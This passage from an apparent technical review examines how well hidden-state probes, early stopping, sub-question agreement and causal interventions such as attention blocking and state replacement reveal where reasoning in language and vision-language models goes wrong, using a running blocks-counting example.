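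*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in thinking mode. Each model made about four attempts at each of 35,854 hard mathematics problems. The researchers split the reasoning traces at blank lines and merged the pieces until every step had at least 400 tokens. For each incorrect trace, they ran 8 or 16 rollouts from the bare problem, from each of the first two steps, and from every second step after that.

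A prefix is recoverable if the model can still reach a correct answer from it. Let r_t be the share of rollouts from step t that succeed. The researchers take the highest share at that step or any later one:

V_t = max(r_t, r_{t+1}, …, r_T)

where T is the last step. The failing step is the first step at which V_t is 0.1 or less. For example, suppose the successes out of eight rollouts are 6, 4, 0, 2, 0 and 0 at steps 0 to 5. V_t is then 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, so the failing step is step 4. The zero at step 2 does not count, because two rollouts succeeded one step later.

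This definition gives three types of incorrect trace, with the following shares for the 8-billion-parameter model:

- Capability gap (53%): the trace is unrecoverable from the start.
- Single-step failure (38%): the trace is recoverable at first and becomes unrecoverable at some later step.
- Near miss (9%): the trace is still recoverable at every tested step but ends with a wrong answer.

More than half of the incorrect traces therefore had no failing step in this sense, and a method that always identifies one would give misleading results. The share of capability gaps may be somewhat too high, because some rollouts from early steps may have run out of tokens. Each rollout was limited to 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could use about 16,000.

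The failing step can also come later than the first mistake. In the blocks trace, the model leaves out a block in step 4. Suppose 6 of 16 rollouts from the end of that step add "Wait, there is a fifth block" and answer B, but none from the end of step 5 do. The failing step is then step 5.

The researchers first trained a probe to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Because the probe was a small transformer with 15 to 17 million parameters that read the hidden states of all steps up to that point, it was far more flexible than a linear probe. At the end of the trace, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A baseline that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's advantage was below 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for crediting the hidden states.

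An incorrect trace counted as missed if this probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct. For the larger model, the probe missed 81% of single-step failures, 80% of capability gaps and 47% of near misses. High miss rates are unsurprising at this cutoff, because only about 17% of that model's traces were incorrect and a well-calibrated probe will usually predict success. The difference between the types is more informative, and suggests that the probe often gives a higher chance of being correct to a trace the model could not have recovered from than to one it still could have.

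Even that difference depends on the probe's training. A second probe, trained on the same hidden states but with rollout results as labels for the incorrect traces, ranked the two types in the opposite order. It gave a random single-step failure a higher score than a random near miss 40% of the time, compared with 76% for the first probe. The two probes also differed in several other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause.

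The first probe's predictions can also be used to test directly whether a curve bends at the failing step. For the larger model, the predicted chance of success was 3.5 percentage points lower at the failing step than at other steps, and 0.5 points lower than at steps in a similar position in the trace. For the smaller model, there was no detectable difference from steps in a similar position. A half-point drop may show up in an average over thousands of traces, but it would be of little use for finding the failing step in a single trace.

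### Probes against a rule based on length

Failing steps tend to come late in a trace, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. The researchers therefore compared their probes with a rule that always predicts the same relative position. They fitted that position on other problems and counted a prediction as right if it was within two steps of the failing step.

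For the smaller model, a probe trained on the failing steps themselves and applied to the finished trace correctly located 46.3% of 2,289 held-out single-step failures, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs, but the two look roughly tied, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to +1.4 points. In about a third of cases, only one of them was right. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training setup, but under another the interval for the difference included zero.

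Another comparison comes close to combining the two curves. The researchers tested two other probes, one trained on rollout results and the other on final answers. They tested each with hidden states alone, then with five added statistics of the next-word distribution, including token entropy. The table shows how often each probe came within two steps of the failing step.

| Model | Training labels | Hidden states | Hidden states and next-word statistics | Length rule |
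|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Rollout results | 36.4% | 34.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Final answers | 30.4% | 34.2% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rollout results | 42.9% | 40.5% | 50.3% |

The added statistics helped in one case and hurt in two, and no combination matched the length rule. The statistics measure uncertainty about the next word at one position per step, so answer entropy might do better.

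A probe that reads only the trace so far also cannot always tell whether a step is the failing one, because that can depend on later steps. Suppose two traces are identical through step 4, where no rollout succeeds. In one, some rollouts succeed again from step 6, and in the other none ever do. Step 4 can be the failing step only in the second trace, but the hidden states up to that point are the same in both. The researchers did not measure how often such cases occur. These cases also do not explain why the probe that read finished traces did not beat the rule, since it had access to the later steps.

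The researchers acknowledge several limits to their negative result. Because of a padding error, they recorded each hidden state up to 512 tokens too early, so for about half of the traces, the state they used for the final step came from an earlier one. The labels are also noisy. Of 815 traces labeled as single-step failures using one set of rollouts, 84 received a different label using a second set. The researchers think this noise matters more than the padding error, and they don't rule out that a better probe could find the failing step. Their results cover only one family of text-only models on hard mathematics.

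The steps in the Qwen3 study would also be too long for visual questions. Tian and colleagues report that the reasoning of Vision-R1, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, averages 291 tokens over six benchmarks, so a typical trace would fit inside a single step.

### Stopping a vision-language model sooner

Tian and colleagues took questions that Vision-R1 answered wrongly after full reasoning, interrupted its reasoning at commas, full stops and line breaks, and made it answer immediately. GPT-5 had sorted these errors by their main cause, with 55.23% in perceiving the image and 33.05% in logic.

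Tian and colleagues report that stopping early could recover 32.35% of perception errors, but elsewhere they say it could recover most of them. The two statements would agree if 32.35% were a share of all errors, because that would be about 59% of perception errors.

An error counted as recoverable if the forced answer was right at any earlier cut. The researchers acknowledge that this measure is loose. It in effect uses the answer key to pick the best stopping point afterwards, which a system in use cannot do. Five independent guesses among four options include the right one 76% of the time, so even a model that guessed at random could have most of its errors counted as recoverable.

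The appendix gives results for fixed stopping points, which are more informative:

| Point at which the model had to answer | Errors recovered |
|---|---|
| 20% of the trace | 4.5% |
| 40% | 5.1% |
| 60% | 8.8% |
| 80% | 7.6% |
| Any of the four | 15.4% |

Allowing a choice among only four points raises the recovery rate to 15.4%, nearly double the best rate at a single point. If recoveries at the four points were independent, the rate would be about 24%. It is lower because the same errors often recovered at more than one point, which is some evidence that these answers were more than random guesses. Yes/no questions could explain part of the overlap, because they are easy to guess at every point.

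The table also omits the correct answers that early stopping would make wrong. Vision-R1 answers 61.4% of MMStar questions correctly. If the 8.8% applied to that benchmark, stopping at 60% of the trace would correct about 3.4 answers per 100 questions, but the net gain would be smaller because some correct answers would become wrong. This is compatible with the accuracy curves, which ended a little over 2% below their peak on MMStar and HallusionBench. Longer reasoning seems to do some net harm on these benchmarks, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

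If the forced answer is right 60% of the way through the trace but wrong at the end, it changed somewhere in the last 40%. This doesn't show that the model lost visual information, because it might have made an arithmetic mistake, or the earlier answer might have been a lucky guess that further reasoning replaced with a wrong one.

Tian and colleagues have more direct evidence about perception. At 20 positions along the reasoning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they inserted a short claim about the image and had the model judge it with "yes" or "no". Half of the claims were true. Accuracy fell along the trace to nearly the 50% expected from guessing. This is the nearest thing to a curve for visual facts over a reasoning trace, although it measures the model's stated answers, not what a probe can decode.

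The fall has at least two possible explanations besides lost perception. GPT-5 wrote the claims from the image without seeing the question, so many of them concern things the model had no reason to keep track of. A model that answered "yes" to every interruption late in a trace would also score exactly 50%, however well it could see. Reporting the share of "yes" answers at each position would help rule this out. After Tian and colleagues trained the model with rewards for judging such claims, its accuracy stayed at about 90% throughout the trace. The training may have improved the model's use of the image, but it may also have taught the model to handle the interruptions.

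### Locating a failure from sub-questions

*TRACE* (Imani, Moon and colleagues, 2026) looks for the failing step in a vision-language model's reasoning without using hidden states or output probabilities. A model first breaks a problem into sub-questions and records which ones depend on which. For the blocks, the sub-questions might cover the colour to count, the colour of each block and the total. Models then answer all the sub-questions several times, and each set of answers forms one path. In a path with a wrong final answer, the first failure step is the earliest sub-question whose answer differs from the majority answer.

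Agreement among sampled answers is closely related to answer entropy, which is zero when all samples agree. *TRACE* therefore in effect measures uncertainty about each intermediate fact as well as the final answer. Agreement carries some information about success. For GPT-4.1 on MMMU-Pro, it averaged 0.907 in paths that led to a correct answer and 0.787 in the others.

However, the majority can be wrong, as one of the paper's examples seems to show. In this geometry problem, the correct value of angle A is 25°. Most paths give 80° for angle AOC, but one gives 130° and ends with 65° for angle A. Imani and colleagues mark the 130° as the first failure and explain that angle A is half of angle AOC. By that rule, the majority's 80° would make angle A 40°, which is also wrong.

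An earlier step in the path gave angle COD as 50°. If A, O and D lie on one line, as they do in the usual version of this problem, angle AOC is 180° − 50° = 130°. OA and OC are both radii of the circle, so triangle AOC is isosceles and angle A is (180° − 130°)/2 = 25°. The step the method marked as the failure would then be correct, and the mistake would be in the next step, which halves 130° to get 65°.

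## Testing by intervention whether the information mattered

A model may answer correctly more often when a probe can read the fifth block's colour, even if the colour has no effect on the answer. Suppose there are 100 sharp images and 100 blurred ones. The probe and the model are each right on 90% of the sharp images and 50% of the blurred ones, and within each group their successes are independent. Over all 200 images, the model is right 76% of the time when the probe is right and 57% of the time when the probe is wrong, only because blur makes both tasks harder.

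Comparing steps instead of images has the same weakness. As a trace gets longer, the answer settles and attention to the image falls, so almost any two of these measures, including text length, will correlate. The causation can also run the other way, since a model might settle on A first and then stop encoding a colour no longer needed for the answer. An intervention avoids these problems by changing one thing in the model's input, states or attention, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the answer changes.

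### Four tests on the blocks

In the five-step trace from the previous section, the model skips the fifth block in step 4 and answers A (one) instead of B (two). Suppose the researcher runs 100 rollouts from the end of step 3, just before the model counts, and 60 end with B and 40 with A. The researcher then repeats the rollouts with one of four changes.

The first intervention blocks attention to the image. The researcher adds −∞ to the attention scores between every new position and the image positions, which makes the corresponding attention weights zero. The remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one. If the image had 20% of the attention, every other weight increases by a quarter. Earlier states still contain any image information they have already absorbed, which can be a lot. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found in *What's in the Image?* that models could write surprisingly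 detailed descriptions using only the states at the question positions.

The second is to replace the stored image states with those of another image. If the fifth block is white in the other image, a model that reads its colour at this point should answer A more often. But A is also the model's usual mistake, so general damage could have the same effect. It helps to repeat the test with an image in which the fourth block is blue as well, so that the right answer is C (three). A rise in C answers would be hard to explain as damage. As controls, the researcher can reinsert the original image's states or use those of an image that differs from the original only in the colour of the table. Neither should change the answers.

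The third is to remove or restore a direction in the hidden state. Let u be a vector of length one along which states for a blue fifth block differ from states for a white one, and let h be the current state. The researcher replaces h with

h′ = h + (m − u·h)u

The intervention sets the value of the state h along u to m and leaves the components at right angles to u unchanged. For example, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the value along u is 2, and setting it to 3 gives h′ = (2.6, 1.8). If m is the average value over all images, the change removes the colour information along u. If m is the average over images with a blue fifth block, the change restores the information that the block is blue. A change of the same size in a random direction serves as a control.

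The fourth intervention is to supply the fact as text by adding "The fifth block is blue" after step 3. The control is to add a sentence of similar length about something irrelevant, such as the table.

| Change | If the answers change | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Block attention to the image | B becomes rarer: the later steps were reading something useful from the image. | The existing states and text are enough to reach B. |
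| Replace the image states | The answers move towards the other image's count: the later steps take colours from these states. | The model gets the colours elsewhere or has already counted. |
| Remove the colour direction | B becomes rarer: the later steps depend on this direction. | The model does not use the colour, or has another copy of it. |
| Restore the colour direction | B becomes more common: the missing colour contributed to the miscount. | The error has another cause, or the model does not read this direction. |
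| Supply the colour as text | B becomes more common: the model can count correctly when it has the fact in words. | The problem is probably in the counting. |

Restoring the colour and supplying it as text both test whether the model would have answered B if it had kept the colour. Neither test is conclusive. The added sentence might help only because it mentions a fifth block, even if the colour was in the model's states all along. A failed attempt to restore the colour is also weak evidence, because later layers may not use the direction that separates the colours well for a probe, as the attempt to change the pedestrian count in the driving simulator suggested.

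### Before and after the model writes the colours

*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi et al., 2026) applied three of these tests to Qwen2.5-VL-32B: blocking attention, replacing image states and supplying text. The main task used images of coloured shapes in four quadrants. For example, the researchers first asked which quadrant contains the only red triangle, and supplied the correct reply. They then asked how many blue objects that quadrant contains. The quadrant always held three objects, so the answer depended on the colours of the other two, which the first reply did not mention.

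The model reasoned in writing before it answered the second question. Osaka and colleagues blocked its attention to the image either from just before it wrote the first of the two colours or from the point where its text contained enough to determine the count. They compared accuracy with runs in which these later positions could still attend to the image.

| Access while the model processed the second question | Loss when blocked before the colours | Loss when blocked after them |
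|---|---|---|
| Image available | 16.7 points | 0.0 points |
| Image blocked | 29.0 points | 1.4 points |

The model therefore needed the image until it had written down the relevant colours, even though its earlier states contained some image information.

Each of these losses was measured on 72 to 96 responses, and some responses never reached the second point. The difference between the two points also appeared among the 85 responses that reached both with the image available. A loss of zero is a net figure, so some answers may have improved while others got worse. Even if none of the 85 answers had changed, the true rate of change could be as high as about 4%.

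Blocking could reduce accuracy just by disrupting the model. Osaka and colleagues therefore replaced the stored image states with those of a recoloured image that had a different correct count. The model's answers shifted towards the new count when the states were replaced before it wrote the colours, but the researchers observed no shift when they replaced them afterwards. Reinserting the original image's states reproduced the same text in all 59 cases they checked, and recolouring an object in another quadrant reduced accuracy by only 1.2 points (95% interval −2.3 to 4.6). The earlier loss of accuracy is therefore unlikely to come from general disruption.

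They also supplied the colours as text. When the prompt listed every object's colour, shape and location, blocking the image no longer reduced overall accuracy. The same list without colours did not consistently prevent the drop, and neither did unrelated text of the same length. In another comparison, the first reply also described the objects in the quadrant, giving either their colours and shapes or only their shapes. The first exchange had the same total length in both versions. Blocking the image had almost no effect when the reply included colours, but it reduced accuracy when the reply gave only shapes. The effect of blocking the image therefore depended on the content of the added text rather than its length.

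Some of these patterns also appeared with photographs. Supplying the relevant colour as text protected answers about objects in GQA, a benchmark of questions about real images, but in this test the colour was itself the answer. On counting questions from TallyQA, blocking the image during written reasoning reduced accuracy, while blocking it during a direct answer did not. Direct answers still depended on the image, but the model had already extracted the necessary information while processing the question. Written reasoning did not improve accuracy on these questions, but it seems to have made the model depend on continued access to the image.

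The reasoning instruction alone does not explain this difference. When Osaka and colleagues kept the instruction but made the model answer immediately, blocking the image caused no observed loss.

The experiment does not show that writing the colours caused the model's dependence on the image to fall. By the later point, the model had also generated more text, and its answer may already have been fixed. The researchers located the two points with a rule that used the true colours. They developed this rule on the same images and did not check it against an independent annotator. They compared the two points in only one model, on artificial images.

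### The same words after different access

Two traces can contain the same words but different visual information. Osaka and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of responses from runs in which the words of the second question could attend to the image and from runs in which they could not. They fed these tokens back to the model, either allowing or blocking the question's attention to the image, and recomputed the hidden states each time. They then blocked attention to the image from token 65 onwards.

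| Question's access when the model wrote the opening | Question's access in the replay | Accuracy without later blocking | Accuracy with later blocking | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Available | 87% | 81% | 6 points |
| Available | Blocked | 80% | 66% | 14 points |
| Blocked | Available | 83% | 67% | 16 points |
| Blocked | Blocked | 69% | 33% | 36 points |

With identical openings, the loss was larger when the question had no access to the image, by 8 points in the first pair of rows (95% interval 1 to 15) and by 20 points in the second (9 to 31). When the question has access, the states at its words can contain colours that the text never mentions, and later positions can use those states. So the visible text does not fully determine how much a model still depends on the image.

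The last row probably exaggerates the effect. The model would also get 33% accuracy by always giving the same number, and in 43 of its 67 errors it answered that the object from the first question was the only one present. The 36-point loss may therefore reflect one recurring mistake more than the amount of missing information. The first pair of rows does not have this problem, although its interval comes close to zero.

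The effect also varies between models. When InternVL3-14B generated its responses freely, access during the question affected how much was lost by blocking at the start of the response, but not by blocking later. The researchers did not establish the result for that model when the responses had identical openings.

This complicates the comparison of traces with matching text. If two traces about blocks both reach "So I need to count the blue blocks", the model may already have the count in its states in one trace and still need the image to get it in the other.

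### Latent visual tokens

The clearest case of a probe result checked by intervention comes from models that reason partly without words. Before answering, these models generate a series of latent visual tokens, which are vectors that they feed back into themselves as input. Developers train these vectors to resemble the encoded part of the image that matters for the question, so the vectors might be expected to carry the visual information the answer depends on.

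Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, trained five variants of Qwen2.5-VL-3B to test this on V*Bench, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in cluttered images. A linear probe predicted the correct letter from either the last latent token or the state that produces the answer. They then corrupted the latent tokens during generation by setting them to zero, adding random noise, or replacing them with those from another question.

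| Variant | Model accuracy | Probe at the answer state | Probe at the latent token | Change with zeros | Change with another question's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.2% | 69.1% | 32.5% | −2.6 | +1.6 |
| Noise added in training | 71.7% | 66.0% | 41.9% | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Image matching stopped partway | 69.6% | 64.9% | 33.0% | −1.0 | +2.1 |
| Two training stages | 57.1% | 50.2% | 35.6% | 0.0 | +2.1 |
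| Three training stages | 57.1% | 48.7% | 34.6% | +2.1 | +2.6 |

The probe could decode the answer from positions after the latent tokens but hardly from the latent tokens themselves. Always guessing the most common letter would be right 37% of the time. The probe's accuracy at the latent token was higher than that for only one variant, by a margin that could be due to chance. The largest change in accuracy from corrupting the latent tokens was a gain of 4.2 points, or eight questions, from adding noise.

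The two results support each other because each test covers a weakness in the other. The probe had to predict the answer's letter, so it could miss a useful visual fact. A latent token might encode that a small umbrella is red without encoding whether "red" is option A or option C. The corruption test does not depend on the token encoding that letter. If the answers depended heavily on the colour in the latent token, setting the token to zero should have reduced accuracy considerably.

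However, the models could still attend to the image when the latent tokens were corrupted. The small changes show that the models did not need these tokens, but the models may still have used them when they were intact. Replacing the tokens with those from another question is a slightly stronger test, because the replacements could lead the model to a wrong answer. But the researchers chose the replacements at random, and tokens from an unrelated image may mean nothing for the current question. Using tokens from a nearly identical image with a different answer would show whether the model's answer changes to match them.

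The variants' accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 71.7%, even though corrupting the tokens made little difference. Zhang, Fang and Liang attribute this range to changes that training made to the language model's shared parameters, and argue that the tokens themselves contributed little. The variants whose latent tokens most resembled their image targets were also the least accurate. With only five variants from one small model, this correlation is weak evidence of a general pattern, but it shows that a close match to the image target does not guarantee a better answer.

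### Changing the image during the reasoning

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* introduces VisualSwap, which replaces the image after the model has reasoned about it, adds a first-person sentence stating that the model will check the figure again, and lets the model continue. The test uses 800 pairs of similar images built from four benchmarks, and the two images in each pair have different correct answers. In one pair, a purple cube becomes cyan, so subtracting the purple objects leaves a different number.

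All 15 models tested did worse after the swap, and reasoning-trained models usually lost the most. Accuracy fell by 48.3 points for the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B and 17.9 for the Instruct version. The Thinking version of ERNIE-4.5-VL had the largest drop, 60.3 points, from 79.9% to 19.6%.

These drops are slightly too large for most of the Thinking models. The researchers define the baseline as accuracy on the new image, but the baseline figures they use match their separate results for the old image. ERNIE's accuracy on the new image alone was 76.0%, so its drop should be 56.4 points. The correction hardly affects the conclusion.

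Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for these failures because of how the researchers swapped the images. They processed the whole context again with the new image, which replaced the stored image states and the states at every word of the old reasoning. Only the words themselves still carried information about the old image, so a model that continued to count the purple cube must have relied on what it had written.

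The models could also still use the new image, since their accuracy recovered when a user told them to check it again. The accuracy of the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B rose to 85.4%, about the same as its 84.4% on the new image alone. The failures therefore point to reliance on existing text, not to a loss of visual information.

The researchers also doubled the attention weights on the image tokens. This raised accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking and from 46.6% to 54.5% for the Instruct version. They interpret this as evidence that too little visual attention causes the failure. But doubling the image's weights also reduces the text's relative weight, so the gain could come from weakening the influence of the old reasoning. Reducing attention to that reasoning without favouring the image would help separate the two explanations.

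Relying on the text is usually reasonable because, in normal use, the text describes the same image. But when the first reading is wrong, this reliance can lead the model to repeat the error even after writing that it will check.

When Osaka and colleagues replaced the image states late in a response, they kept the text states computed from the original image, so the old answer could have come from those states or from the words already written. VisualSwap recomputed the text states, so only the words could have carried the old answer. VisualSwap used a different task and different models, but it shows that written text alone can be enough to make a model keep its old answer.

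### What a disturbed model can do

The main objection to these tests is that blocking or removing something may show what a model can do when disturbed rather than what it normally does. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence for this objection in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They studied two routes from the image to a one-word answer. Visual information goes straight from the image states to the final position on the direct route, and passes through the question positions first on the text route.

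To test whether Qwen3-VL-4B normally relies on the states at the image positions or those at the question positions, the researchers ran it on pairs of images with the same question but different answers. They then copied the question states from one run into the other, so that the question states and the image states supported different answers. When naming an object, the model gave the answer supported by the image states in 100% of cases with artificial images and 96.7% with photographs. When describing where one object was relative to another, it gave the answer supported by the question states in 98.0% of cases with artificial images and 91.4% with photographs.

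Naming an object therefore seems to depend on the direct route. But when the researchers stopped the final position from attending to the image, naming accuracy did not fall on artificial images and rose by 1.4 points on photographs. Someone who saw only this result would conclude that the model did not use the direct route.

A third test explains the discrepancy. The researchers replaced the image with random noise and inserted question states from a run with the original image. The model still named the object correctly for 100% of artificial images and 81.9% of photographs. The question states already contained enough information to answer. The model normally relied mainly on the image, but it could use these states when the image was unavailable.

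Such a fallback could mislead a researcher who studies the blocks. If the model still answers B after losing access to the image at step 3, it may normally read the blocks' colours from the image in step 4 but use copies of them elsewhere when it can't. The result would show that the later reading is unnecessary, but it wouldn't rule out that the reading normally happens.

The result of an intervention also depends on how much it removes. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA's accuracy at identifying objects fell by more than 70% when they removed the object's image tokens. This need not conflict with the result from Salazar and colleagues, because removing the tokens can cut off both routes, whereas blocking the final position's attention cuts off only one.

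Salazar and colleagues recommend combining all three tests. Copying states between paired images shows which route the model follows when the two conflict, blocking shows whether it needs that route, and the noise test shows whether the other route is sufficient. For the first test, they also measure how far the copied states move the model towards the other image's answer:

restoration = (P_copied − P_original) / (P_other − P_original)

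Each P is the probability the model gives to the other image's answer, measured after copying, on the original image or on the other image. In the blocks example, suppose the other image has a white fifth block, so its answer is A. If the model gives A a probability of 4% on the original image, 90% on the other image and 47% after copying, the score is (47 − 4)/(90 − 4) = 0.5, so copying the states moved the probability of A halfway to its value on the other image.

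Replacing image states, as Osaka and colleagues did, answers the objection better than blocking does, because researchers can predict which wrong answer the replacement should cause. *Gaze Heads* (2026) also made a directed change. It altered which part of the image 100 selected attention heads could read, and the model described the chosen region instead. General damage would be unlikely to make the model describe a different region correctly. The effect did not appear in model families whose developers had kept the image encoder fixed during training.

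Copying states makes two sources of information conflict in a way the model would never encounter in normal use. The model might then rely on whichever source is stronger, even if it normally combines the two. Reinserting the same image's states and changing irrelevant details can rule out some kinds of damage, but these checks cannot show how the model behaves when its sources agree.

The route can also depend on the prompt. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, Qwen3-VL-4B relied more on the question positions to name objects, although its accuracy barely changed. An intervention on the blocks should therefore use the same prompt and answer options as the probe and entropy measurements it checks.

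Their main experiments cover one-word answers, so they do not show how well the fallback works during a long trace. Results from Osaka and colleagues suggest that the fallback can be incomplete. Their model kept all the states it had computed from the image but still lost 16.7 points when they blocked access before it had written the colours.
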